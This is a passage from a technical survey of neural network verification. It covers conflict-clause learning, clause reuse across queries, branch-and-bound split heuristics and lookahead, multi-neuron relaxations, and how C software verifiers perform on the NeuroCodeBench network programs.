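Network verifiers normally record a set of phases instead of a condition on values. This avoids the main problem with caching in dense networks, because neuron p is either active or inactive on every input, whichever inequality decides it. A statement such as "p and r cannot both be active in a violation" therefore means the same thing on every path and is not tied to a particular line of code.

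Such a statement is called a conflict clause. SAT solvers have long used conflict clauses to avoid repeating failed searches. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) adapts the method in a verifier called NeuralSAT, which represents each neuron's phase with a true-or-false variable. According to *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), NeuralSAT chooses phases, propagates their logical consequences, then uses linear programming and over-approximation to test whether a violation is still possible. If not, it learns a clause and backtracks.

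### Extracting a clause from an infeasibility proof

The simplest conflict clause lists every decision on the failed branch. This is correct but often longer than necessary, because some of the decisions may have been irrelevant to the failure. A proof of infeasibility identifies the relevant ones.

If a system of linear constraints has no solution, then by Farkas' lemma some weighted sum of the constraints gives a contradiction, such as 0 < −2. The weights are a proof that anyone can check by computing the sum. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) uses this proof to build a clause. Its algorithm traces each bound in the sum to its source. If the bound came from a decision, the algorithm adds that decision to the clause. If the verifier derived the bound from earlier ones, the algorithm repeats the procedure on that derivation. Bounds given with the query add nothing to the clause.

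In the running example, let a and b lie between 0 and 4 again, with positive outputs forbidden. Suppose that the verifier has decided that p is active and then that r is active. The following facts are enough to show that the output cannot be positive:

1. ReLU(p) is at least p, so −ReLU(p) is at most −(h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 − 2).
2. h2 and h3 are never negative, so dropping them can only raise this bound, to −h1 − h4 + 2.
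3. If q and r are active, they contribute 3(h1 − 6) + 3(h4 − 6) to the output.
4. If u and −v are active, h1 = a + 2b and h4 = −a + 2b.

Adding these up gives an output of at most

2h1 + 2h4 − 34 = 8b − 34 ≤ −2,

because b is at most 4. This contradicts the requirement that the output be positive.

The algorithm now traces the phases that the proof used. The input bounds alone allow the verifier to treat u as active, whichever phase p is in. The active phases of q and −v follow from r being active, as shown above. The decision about p therefore played no part. Only the decision about r remains, so the clause requires r to be inactive. A verifier that recorded both decisions would still have to rule out an active r separately in the half where p is inactive.

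This tracing requires linking each linear constraint to the phase that introduced it. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes making these links with guard literals, which are logical variables that switch on a neuron's constraints. When a set of constraints is infeasible, the clause follows directly from their guards.

### Long clauses and how to shorten them

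A clause that forbids one combination of k phases excludes 1/2^k of all sign combinations. A clause with three phases excludes one eighth of them, and a clause with 20 excludes about one in a million. Long clauses also take longer to imply a phase, because all but one of their phases must already match the current branch.

Dense layers tend to lengthen clauses because a bound on one pre-activation usually depends on bounds for every neuron in the previous layer, and each of those may depend on a different decision. A contradiction in the last layer can then involve most of the decisions on the branch. In a program that tests unrelated bytes, a contradiction usually involves only the few tests that read the same byte.

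A learned clause is never longer than the list of decisions, however many neurons the network has. For neurons the verifier has not split, the proof uses relaxations that hold in both phases, so the clause does not need to include them. Verifiers that need fewer splits therefore learn shorter clauses.

In Ehlers's experiments, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that a small network would not read a handwritten 3 as a 4 if each pixel, except those near the border, changed by up to 8% of full intensity. With changes of up to 12%, Planet was still running after four hours and had learned long conflict clauses, which Ehlers took as a sign that the problem was difficult.

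Planet uses elastic filtering to shorten clauses. It allows each phase constraint to be violated and solves a linear program that keeps the total violation small. It then makes the most violated constraint strict and repeats this until the linear program becomes infeasible. The strict constraints alone are now contradictory, so the clause needs only their phases. Ehlers found the resulting clauses much shorter, but every round requires solving another linear program.

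PICID avoids most of this work because it starts from a proof the solver has already produced. It then shortens the proof with a method from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). That method first discards derived bounds that the final contradiction doesn't use. It then tries to remove further dependencies from the remaining steps, which may make more bounds unnecessary. Its best version shortened proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and increased verification time by 7% to 20%. Clauses may shrink by a different amount than proofs, because many of the discarded bounds may depend on the same decisions.

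A conflict can also improve the relaxation itself. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, give each unstable neuron a number s between 0 and 1, where 0 means inactive and 1 means active. If a verifier has ruled out violations with neurons 1 and 3 both inactive, it can add the inequality

s_1 + s_3 ≥ 1

to every other subproblem. An ordinary clause has no effect until the verifier has fixed one of these two phases. The inequality can tighten the bounds before then, because the relaxation already contains s_1 and s_3 as fractions. Zhou and colleagues also try to drop neurons that contributed little to the result and test whether the shorter inequality still holds. Their method generates hundreds of useful inequalities in a run, and it solved more queries than other leading verifiers on a wide range of benchmarks,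 including some on large image networks.

### What PICID gained

PICID combines the SAT solver CaDiCaL with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Isac and colleagues compared it with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format as PICID. The benchmarks include ACAS Xu, MNIST networks, SafeNLP's language-task networks and CERSYVE.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Proved safe, Marabou | Proved safe, PICID | Violations found, Marabou | Violations found, PICID |
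|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 82 | 95 | 40 | 42 |
| CERSYVE | 64–198 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| SafeNLP | 128 | 202 | 246 | 578 | 620 |
| MNIST | 512–1,024 | 165 | 209 | 36 | 25 |

On queries without a violation, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times faster on average. On queries with a violation, the speedup factor ranged from 0.66 to 2.9, so PICID was sometimes slower, and it found fewer violations in the MNIST networks. This difference is plausible because a verifier has to cover the whole search space to prove a network safe, and every clause makes that space smaller. When a violation exists, the verifier only has to reach one branch that contains it, so the order of the search can matter more than the amount of pruning.

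The comparison does not isolate the effect of clause learning, because PICID also changes how the verifier chooses the next neuron to split. Running several searches in parallel increased the average speedup for safe queries to between 4 and 10.2 times and raised the number of violations found in the MNIST networks to 54.

In Isac and colleagues' comparison, NeuralSAT still solved more queries than PICID, including all 180 on ACAS Xu, where the parallel version of PICID solved 155. NeuralSAT uses fast over-approximations that PICID leaves out because it is hard to produce detailed proofs of them. Clause learning therefore seems to work best when added to good bounds.

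Rounding errors are a particular risk when a verifier reuses learned clauses, because one wrong clause can hide a violation in many subproblems. More than 99% of PICID's proofs were valid, but it wrongly declared one CERSYVE query safe. The proof for that query did mark the steps PICID could not justify.

### Reusing conflicts in later queries

A conflict clause learned in one query may be wrong for another. In the running example, the clause "r must be inactive" holds if a and b are at most 4 and positive outputs are forbidden. If b may be as large as 5, the input (0, 5) makes r active and gives an output of 6. If outputs below −5 are forbidden instead, the input (0, 3.25) makes r active and gives −8.

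In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) prove that a clause learned in one query remains valid in a later query on the same network if the later query's allowed inputs and forbidden outputs are subsets of the earlier one's. Any violation in the later query would also have been a violation in the earlier one. Their tool, built on Marabou and CaDiCaL, stores the clauses from each query and loads them whenever this condition holds. At each node of the search, the SAT solver checks whether the stored clauses rule out the current phases or imply others.

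They tested this on three tasks that produce many related queries:

- **Robustness radius.** The tool looks for the largest ε at which an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons still classifies all nearby images correctly. It tries different values of ε by binary search and inherits clauses only from larger values.
- **Input splitting.** If a query takes too long, the tool divides its input region in two and passes all the clauses on to both halves. The 491 queries come from training a safety certificate for a spacecraft docking controller.
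- **Explanation.** The tool looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to determine how a network classifies a traffic sign.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded per task | Times they pruned or implied a phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splitting | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explanation | 848.52 pixels | 844.21 pixels | 92.14 | 2.30 |

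Reusing conflicts made input splitting 1.92 times faster and the radius search 1.35 times faster. It also raised the number of images that the radius search solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The explanations became only 0.5% smaller, although the tool reached small explanations sooner. The explanation result covers only 70 of 1,000 images, because the others produced no conflicts that the tool could reuse.

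The number of recorded clauses is a poor measure of their usefulness. Input splitting had about 22 useful effects per 100 clauses, the radius search 8 and the explanation task 2.5, and their gains followed the same order. One reason for the low numbers may be that the tool records every decision on a failed branch without shortening the clause. Elsaleh and colleagues leave this to future work. PICID's proof analysis could supply shorter clauses, and both tools already use Marabou and CaDiCaL.

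## Choosing which path or neuron to explore next

Conflict clauses let a verifier skip parts of a search, but it still has to choose what to explore next. Symbolic execution engines face a similar choice, but only some of their strategies work on networks. In a network, unlike in a program, a verifier can fix the phase of any neuron first, even one in the last layer.

### Search orders from symbolic execution

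Baldoni and colleagues name depth-first and breadth-first search as the most common strategies. Depth-first search follows one path to its end and then returns to the most recent fork with an unexplored branch. It uses little memory, but it can get stuck in loops and recursive calls. Breadth-first search advances all paths together. It needs more memory and takes a long time to finish any one path, but it reaches varied behavior early.

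A network has no loops in which a depth-first search could get stuck, and the search stores at most one postponed branch per neuron. Breadth-first search loses its main advantage because a path produces no output until it has passed through every layer. On the running example, breadth-first search would have ten partial paths open before it completed the first one.

Random path selection still works on networks, but it is biased toward paths with few forks, and the number of forks has no clear connection with where the violations are. If the engine tosses a fair coin at every fork of the running example, it reaches five of the 13 paths with probability 1/8 each and four others, including the path of (3, 2), with probability 1/32 each.

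### Why coverage soon stops helping

Many engines steer toward code that no test has run yet. KLEE, for example, can weight a partial path by its distance from the nearest uncovered instruction and by whether it has recently reached new code. This makes sense for ordinary software, since a test can't expose a bug in a line it never runs.

An engine exploring a translated network covers every branch almost immediately, and after that branch coverage cannot help it choose between paths. As noted earlier, two inputs are enough to take both branches of all seven if-statements in the running example, but they produce only two of the 13 patterns. The same happens in larger networks. Suppose that each of 96 neurons is active for half of all inputs, independently of the others. After ten random inputs, the expected number of neurons that were always active or always inactive is 96/2^9, or about 0.2.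 Those ten inputs cover at most ten patterns, whereas a network of this size with two input variables typically has more than 4,000.

In 2017, a system for testing neural networks called DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% coverage. Two inputs were enough for LeNet-1, a small network that classifies MNIST digits, because most inputs activate nearly all its neurons. Neuron coverage is also weaker than branch coverage, since a neuron counts as covered even if no test makes it inactive. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates some of them on language models.

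*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposes stricter criteria based on MC/DC, a standard for avionics software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The network version, sign-sign coverage, requires two inputs for each pair of neurons in neighboring layers. Between the two inputs, both neurons must change phase while all other neurons in the earlier layer keep theirs. Three layers of 32 neurons have 2,048 such pairs, so 4,096 inputs are enough to cover every pair that can be covered.

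A neuron's value can change while its phase stays the same, which weakens the analogy with MC/DC. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a neuron turns off between two inputs, and so does a neuron in the next layer, whose pre-activation falls from 0.8 to −14. The pair counts as covered, but a different neuron causes the entire fall below zero. That neuron's output rises from 0 to 2, though it counts as active for both inputs. Without that rise, the later neuron's pre-activation would be 0, which Sun and colleagues treat as active.

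According to *NPC* (2022), a few inputs can satisfy a coarse coverage criterion, but a fine-grained one needs a huge number. Even full coverage under these criteria can leave most activation patterns in a large network untested, so it can't replace a proof.

### Following one concrete input

In dynamic symbolic execution, the engine runs the program on one input, records the path condition, negates one branch condition and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies the resulting condition. It then repeats the process with the new input.

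This still works on networks because it avoids the explosion instead of solving it. The amount of computation depends on how many paths the engine chooses to follow, not on how many exist. Path mispredictions, a common problem in ordinary software, also nearly disappear. A new input can take a different path from the one the engine predicted, for example because the program calls external code that the engine can't track. Baldoni and colleagues cite misprediction rates above 60% for one tool. A translated network makes no external calls, so only rounding errors should cause mispredictions.

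In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) apply concolic (combined concrete and symbolic) testing to networks because they consider covering all activation patterns intractable. To flip one neuron, they hold the phases of all earlier layers fixed, ignore the later layers and use a linear program to find the nearest suitable input.

In the running example, r is inactive at (3, 2). If distance is the larger of the changes in a and b, the nearest points that satisfy −a + 2b > 6 with the first-layer phases held fixed are just beyond (4/3, 11/3). The same method fails from (3, 1) because −v is inactive there, which gives r a pre-activation of −6 for every input with those first-layer phases. Since r can be activated from (3, 2), a failed attempt from one input does not show that a neuron can never change phase.

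Sun and colleagues choose what to flip by scaling pre-activations to make layers comparable, then looking for those already close to the required value. Baldoni and colleagues describe a similar strategy for programs. If the target branch requires x = c, the engine prioritizes paths on which |x − c| is small. The idea suits ReLU networks particularly well because every pre-activation and output changes continuously with the input.

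DeepCheck, the 2018 tool that Gopinath and colleagues built around their translation, can find pixels that change an image's label by exploring a single path. It follows the image's path, makes one pixel symbolic and uses Z3 to check whether some value of that pixel changes the label without changing the activation pattern. In a test on ten training images and the small MNIST network described earlier, which was 92% accurate, every image had at least one such pixel, and the most vulnerable image had 47 out of 784.

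On a fixed path, the outputs are affine functions of the pixels, so DeepCheck can also rank the pixels without a solver. The most successful ranking multiplied each pixel's value by its coefficient in the output for the predicted label. Trying pixels in this order found an attack within 21 attempts per image, compared with up to 516 when scanning from the top left corner.

If Z3 finds no solution, the result covers only one activation pattern. In the running example, the output at (3, 1) is −4, and changing b leaves it at −4 as long as the pattern stays the same. But b = 4 changes the pattern and gives an output of 1. DeepCheck can therefore find violations but can't prove an image robust, even against changes to a single pixel.

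Such a proof may well be feasible for this network. Varying one pixel traces a line through the input space, and a network with 40 neurons typically has about 40 regions along a line. Checking every region for all 784 pixels would require solving about 31,000 small problems per image.

### Splitting neurons in any order

A symbolic execution engine normally has to take branches in the order the program reaches them. The Maryland program tests γ only if β < 5, so an engine can't begin by splitting on that test. In a feed-forward network, every neuron lies on every path, so a verifier can split on any neuron first.

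Suppose the verifier splits on q first in the running example, with the whole plane as the input region. If q is active, a + 2b exceeds 6, which makes u active, −u inactive and p active. That settles four of the seven phases and leaves three patterns. In one, v is active and r is inactive. In the other two, −v is active and r can have either phase. If q is inactive, ten patterns remain.

If a verifier splits on a later neuron before fixing the phases of earlier ones, the later neuron's condition is usually not a single linear inequality in the inputs. For example, p is active everywhere outside the rectangle with corners at (±1, ±1/2), and no single linear program over a and b can describe that set. A verifier that splits on p first has to give each neuron its own variables, require the pre-activation of p to be positive, and approximate the first-layer neurons whose phases are not yet fixed.

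The order also doesn't change the number of leaves if the verifier visits every feasible pattern. In the running example, a search tree that forks only where both phases are feasible has 13 leaves and 12 forks, whichever neuron it starts with. A good order helps if the verifier can stop before fixing all the phases, as branch and bound allows.

### Branch and bound

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard algorithm. It keeps a queue of subproblems that starts with only the original query.

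1. **Bound.** Take a subproblem from the queue and use relaxations to compute how close its outputs could come to the forbidden set.
2. **Stop if decided.** If the bound rules out a violation, close the subproblem. If every phase is fixed and the bound still allows a violation, the violation is real.
3. **Score.** Otherwise, estimate for each unstable neuron how much a split would help.
4. **Split.** Add two subproblems to the queue, one with the best neuron active and one with it inactive, and return to the first step.

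The property holds if the queue becomes empty. A verifier often runs a fast attack to look for violations before it starts this search.

The bound in the first step can cover many patterns at once. Planet's triangle relaxation holds in both phases of a neuron. For a pre-activation z between l and m, it requires the neuron's output h to be at least 0, at least z, and at most m(z − l)/(m − l). *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the upper limit but replaces the two lower limits with one, h ≥ αz, where the verifier can choose any α from 0 to 1.

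Take the square within 0.5 of (3, 2), with positive outputs forbidden. The neurons v, −v and q are unstable, and there are three patterns. With h2 and h4 as the outputs of v and −v, the network's output is

−(a + 2b + h2 + h4 − 2) + 3 ReLU(q).

The pre-activation of q lies between −0.5 and 2.5, so ReLU(q) ≤ (5/6)(q + 0.5). For the other two neurons, the verifier can use h2 ≥ 0 (α = 0) and h4 ≥ −v (α = 1). Together these give

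output ≤ 2.5a + b − 11.75,

which is at most −0.5 in this square. One inequality has settled all three patterns without a split. With h4 ≥ 0 instead, the bound would be 1 and the verifier would have to continue, so a good choice of α can save splits.

A larger set of inputs may need some splitting. Let a and b lie between 0 and 4, with outputs above 6 forbidden. There are seven patterns, and the true maximum is 4. The same kind of calculation gives

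output ≤ 0.75a + 0.5b + 2 ≤ 7,

which is slightly too high to prove the property. The next table gives the best upper bound on the output after one split, if the verifier recomputes the range of every pre-activation and solves a linear program for each half.

| Neuron split first | Bound if active | Bound if inactive |
|---|---|---|
| v | 1.5 | 7 |
| −v | 7 | 1.5 |
| p | 7 | 0 |
| q | 7 | 0 |
| r | −2 | 6 |

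Splitting on r finishes the proof. The half with r active contains one pattern and the other half contains six, so two leaves cover all seven. Any other first split produces a half with a bound of 7, which needs at least one more split.

The savings are much larger on real networks. Ren and colleagues recorded the search trees of α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier that computes bounds on graphics processors. They used five networks with at least 512 ReLUs each, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The reported tree sizes range from 163 to 2,535 nodes. A tree of 2,535 nodes has 1,268 leaves, whereas 512 neurons allow about 10^154 sign combinations.

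The number of patterns therefore gives only the worst-case amount of work, but exponential growth can still prevent the verifier from finishing in time. On the network with the largest trees, which has 1,024 ReLUs, α-β-CROWN left 47 of 100 queries undecided after 1,000 seconds.

### Scoring the neurons

Computing exact bounds for every possible split, as in the table, would be too slow on a large network. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two common shortcuts. BaBSR estimates the effect of each split from bounds that the verifier already has. FSB uses BaBSR to select a few candidates, then computes new bounds for both halves of each one.

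*Learning to Split* (2025) instead trains a scoring rule with reinforcement learning. To illustrate the problem, it gives a toy network in which splitting one neuron immediately eliminates a branch. Splitting another neuron only shows which of the two inputs is larger, so the verifier has to continue in both halves.

A different kind of score counts how many other neurons become stable. If a split fixes s neurons in one half and t in the other, Davis and colleagues use

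s · t/(s + t + 1),

which favors balanced splits. Fixing nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while fixing five in each scores about 2.3.

This score can also lead to a poor choice. In the query above, making r active fixes all four other unstable neurons, but making it inactive fixes none, so r scores 0. Splitting on v fixes two neurons in one half and one in the other, so v scores 0.5, the highest value, even though r is the only neuron that settles the query in one split. The score measures progress toward fixing phases, which is only indirectly related to the output bound.

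### Looking two splits ahead

FSB accounts for only the immediate effect of a split. Davis and colleagues simulate a second split after each candidate and combine the scores of the resulting subproblems. They do this for 10 to 15 candidates during the first five rounds or levels of the search, then return to the ordinary scoring method. The extra computation is most likely to help early in the search, because a mistake there affects every subproblem below it.

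In Marabou, with BaBSR as the baseline, lookahead raised the number of solved queries from 30 to 47 on NAP, a benchmark of 235 queries that use activation patterns as specifications. The paper's headline gain of 57% comes from this benchmark. On the other 2,120 queries, the number solved rose only from 1,162 to 1,181. Changing the depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number solved on NAP from 47 to 36.

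The gains in α-β-CROWN were smaller but more consistent. On six image networks, lookahead was on average 15% to 24% faster than FSB on proofs that needed branch and bound, and it solved two more queries. On easy queries, simulation takes more time than it saves. One easy query went from 0.22 seconds in Marabou to 2.48 seconds with lookahead, while a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

### Using simulated splits to learn facts

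A simulated split can reveal facts that remain useful whichever neuron the verifier splits. In every row of the table of bounds, the output can't exceed 6 in one half, so any violation must be in the other. Any violation must therefore have v inactive, −v active, p active, q active and r inactive. Only one pattern remains, and its output, 3a + 2b − 16, is at most 4, so the verifier proves the query without a real split. However, testing five neurons in both phases takes ten bound calculations, compared with three for the search that splits on r. The extra work is worthwhile only if it avoids many subproblems later.

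*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) applies this method in two verifiers. Before the search, the verifiers test every unstable neuron in both phases with a fast bound calculation. They record phases that can't occur in a violation and phases that force others, such as "if r is active, q is active". A SAT solver then combines these facts at each node. The verifiers also use the facts to shorten conflict clauses, and they repeat the tests when the search has established new phases for the whole query.

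Their baseline in Marabou already included PICID's clause learning:

| Benchmark | Proved safe, baseline | Proved safe, with lemmas | Violations found, baseline | Violations found, with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| MNIST | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
| SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |

On MNIST, the number of safety proofs rose by 34%, although the tests took 19% of the total time. The loss on SafeNLP is consistent with the earlier results on clause learning. Davis and Wu suggest that the new facts change the order of the search, which can by chance delay reaching the part that contains a violation.

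The lemmas increased the total number of proofs in α-β-CROWN from 405 to 414, adding one to four on each of four benchmarks. The baseline included the cutting planes from Zhou and colleagues. The number of violations found stayed the same because a fast attack had found them all before the search began.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A better relaxation can make splits unnecessary. The usual relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it allows impossible combinations of outputs. In the running example with a and b between 0 and 4, v ranges from −8 to 4. At v = 0, this relaxation lets ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) independently take any values between 0 and 8/3. But ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v) always equals v. Adding this equation forces the two outputs to be equal at v = 0, without fixing either neuron's phase.

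Constraints of this kind take a lot of computation for a whole network, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, adapt a branching score to choose two or three neurons and compute joint constraints only for those. They tighten each constraint by testing all combinations of the chosen neurons' phases and keeping the weakest resulting bound. This does a little case splitting in advance, but the search tree does not grow because the resulting constraint holds in every case.

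Marabou solved 202 of 344 robustness queries with its standard single-neuron bounds, and 301 with initial bounds computed by the method. A version with joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because computing them took too long.

These numbers are only indirect evidence for ReLU networks, because none of the six test networks used ReLU alone. Of the 99 additional queries, 65 came from one network with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Leaky ReLUs also have two phases, so the method may work similarly on ordinary ReLUs.

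### Fixing several neurons at once

Ordinary branch and bound computes a new bound after every split, even when many more splits are clearly needed. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound usually improves steadily along a path of the search tree. Their tool, BMiner, uses the rate of improvement to estimate how many more neurons it must fix, fixes that many at once, and then searches for the exact point where the bound becomes good enough. It still has to check the other half of each split on that path.

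Jumping ahead like this is hard in symbolic execution, because the branches a program will reach next aren't known in advance, whereas all the neurons in a network are.

On 500 queries, the better of BMiner's two versions proved 373 properties, compared with 364 for α-β-CROWN, and reduced average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. When the estimate overshot, BMiner had to backtrack, and the worst slowdown was 16.7%.

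The same experiments included Oliva, a verifier that orders its search to find violations quickly. It found 44 violations, compared with 7 for α-β-CROWN and 12 for BMiner, but proved only 284 properties. The better search order therefore depends on whether the user expects a violation or a proof.

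## Running software verifiers on network code

Most of the verifiers described so far read a network as a list of weight matrices. Someone whose technique is built into a software verifier may prefer to translate the network into C and run the verifier unchanged. Manino and colleagues tried this with eight software verifiers and got poor results. Activation patterns may not be the main reason, because C code adds several other difficulties.

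### The benchmark

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, for the test. Each one sets bounds on its inputs, runs some network code and calls an error function if the result violates a property. The verifier must decide whether any allowed input leads to that call. The answer is yes for 462 programs ("unsafe") and no for 450 ("safe").

Of these programs, 201 contain only a mathematical function, an activation function or a single small layer. The others contain whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. In 80 of these programs the network is recurrent and has smooth activation functions. The remaining 631 programs all use ReLU:

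| ReLU category | Programs | Inputs | ReLU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded | 108 | 2–4 | 8–48 |
| SAT ReLU | 96 | 5–144 | 15–1,152 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 1 | 16–1,024 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 4–8 | 128–512 |
| Probability density | 35 | 3–14 | 64–192 |

Manino and colleagues established the correct answers in advance, in a different way for each type of network:

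- **Lipschitz-bounded networks** have a design that prevents the output from changing faster than the input. The output at the center of the input region therefore gives guaranteed limits for the whole region. For the unsafe programs, 10 million random inputs showed which output values the network can reach.
- **SAT ReLU networks** encode logical formulas. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂" becomes the neuron ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Other neurons check that every input is exactly 0 or 1. The program can reach the error call only if the formula has a solution, and the formulas come from a procedure that fixes in advance whether they have one.
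- **Polynomial networks** have a single input, so it was possible to run them on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3, which is about 2.15 billion values.
- **Reinforcement learning and probability density networks** come from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for dedicated network verifiers. Manino and colleagues replayed each known violation on the C code. For the 125 safe programs, they had to trust the competition's verdicts.

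Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time, four cores and 15 GB of memory per program. It ran with the settings its developers had chosen for the 2024 SV-COMP, the main competition for software verifiers.

### Results

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect verdict on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

| Tool | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict | Correct on the 631 ReLU network programs |
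|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 | 221 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 | 38 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 | 15 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 | 0 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 | 0 |

A tool that always answered "unsafe" would have been right on 462 programs, more than any of the eight.

The average share of correct verdicts was 42% for single layers, 25% for activation functions, 16% for mathematical functions and below 10% for every category of whole networks. ESBMC got 72 of 86 correct on single layers and none wrong, but Manino and colleagues conclude that no tool can reliably check more than one layer at a time.

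Only three tools solved any ReLU networks:

| ReLU category | CBMC | ESBMC | Pinaka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz-bounded (108) | 55 | 16 | 14 |
| SAT ReLU (96) | 41, and 24 wrong | 16 | 1 |
| Polynomial approximation (96) | 45 | 6 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning (296) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability density (35) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PeSCo also gave ten verdicts on SAT ReLU networks, all wrong.

CBMC's lead is less impressive than it looks, because 426 of its 492 verdicts on the whole benchmark were "unsafe". It correctly proved only 66 programs safe, so at least 155 of its 221 correct verdicts on ReLU networks were "unsafe". It also reported violations in 24 of the 48 safe SAT ReLU programs, but when Manino and colleagues ran the networks on the inputs it gave as evidence, no violation occurred. Some of its correct "unsafe" verdicts may therefore have been correct by chance.

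ESBMC made no mistakes but scaled only to very small networks. In the Lipschitz-bounded category, it proved safety only for networks with four neurons per layer, and for wider ones it could only find violations. It solved all the SAT ReLU programs with five logical variables, four of those with eight, and none with more.

### Changes after the benchmark's release

The first version of *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) contained 607 properties. All six tools tested on it gave many incorrect verdicts. SV-COMP then included the benchmark in its 2024 edition, and the tool developers had time to inspect the programs and repair their tools before the competition.

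To measure progress over time, Manino and colleagues ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the newer benchmark. The last six did as follows:

| Version | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 211 | 115 | 586 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 | 176 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 | 181 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 671 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 798 |

The high numbers for 2022 and 2023 came from a bug in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction, a method for proving properties of loops. The bug made ESBMC declare many unsafe programs safe, and nobody noticed until the first benchmark appeared. The fall from 436 correct verdicts to 162 was therefore an improvement in reliability. Improved reliability does not explain the fall in 2026, because the 2024 version had already eliminated incorrect verdicts and solved 48 more programs than the 2026 version.

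NeuroCodeBench 2.0 entered SV-COMP in 2026. Some tools improved, but less than after the first release. This is despite a training phase in which teams can inspect their results and submit repaired versions (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

The official scores show little about how verifiers perform on networks specifically, because SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* puts the network programs in a category called Floats with seven other collections. In the SV-COMP (2026) results, ESBMC scored highest in this category, with 1,009 of 2,371 possible points. CPAchecker scored 824, Pinaka −351 and CBMC −785. Scores can be negative because wrong verdicts lose points. Neither CBMC nor Pinaka had an active team that year. The category has only 429 unsafe programs, fewer than the 462 in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, so it can't contain the whole benchmark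 with unchanged expected verdicts.

### Why dedicated verifiers do better

Manino and colleagues note that dedicated verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, such as adversarial robustness. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million parameters. The 331 reinforcement learning and probability density programs allow a closer comparison, because they are C versions of networks whose verdicts came from dedicated verifiers. CBMC solved 80 of these programs, and the other seven tools solved none.

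Software verifiers and dedicated network verifiers solve different problems. Dedicated verifiers usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers, so the network is exactly affine on each activation region and linear programming can check the property there. A C program rounds after nearly every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and a rounding error near zero can change a neuron's phase. The path condition is then no longer a short list of linear inequalities. Many solvers translate each floating-point addition and multiplication into logic over individual bits, which can make even a single path hard to check.

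Rounding can also make a true property false. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003. Among the programs taken from VNN-COMP, Manino and colleagues had to drop only 2 of 208 unsafe ones because the known violations did not occur in the C code. But a proof about real numbers doesn't guarantee that the C code is safe. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that verification should ideally cover the actual program, or else that its guarantees should carry over to the implementation.

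The test conditions also differed. VNN-COMP teams could use graphics processors and choose their tools' parameters, while the software verifiers ran on four processor cores with general settings. Errors are also harder to detect in VNN-COMP because the correct answer is generally unknown. *SoundnessBench* describes this problem for hard queries that no existing verifier can prove and for which nobody has found a violation. The division between the two kinds of tool has exceptions. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third in 2025, state that its bounds account for floating-point rounding.

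### Possible causes of the failures

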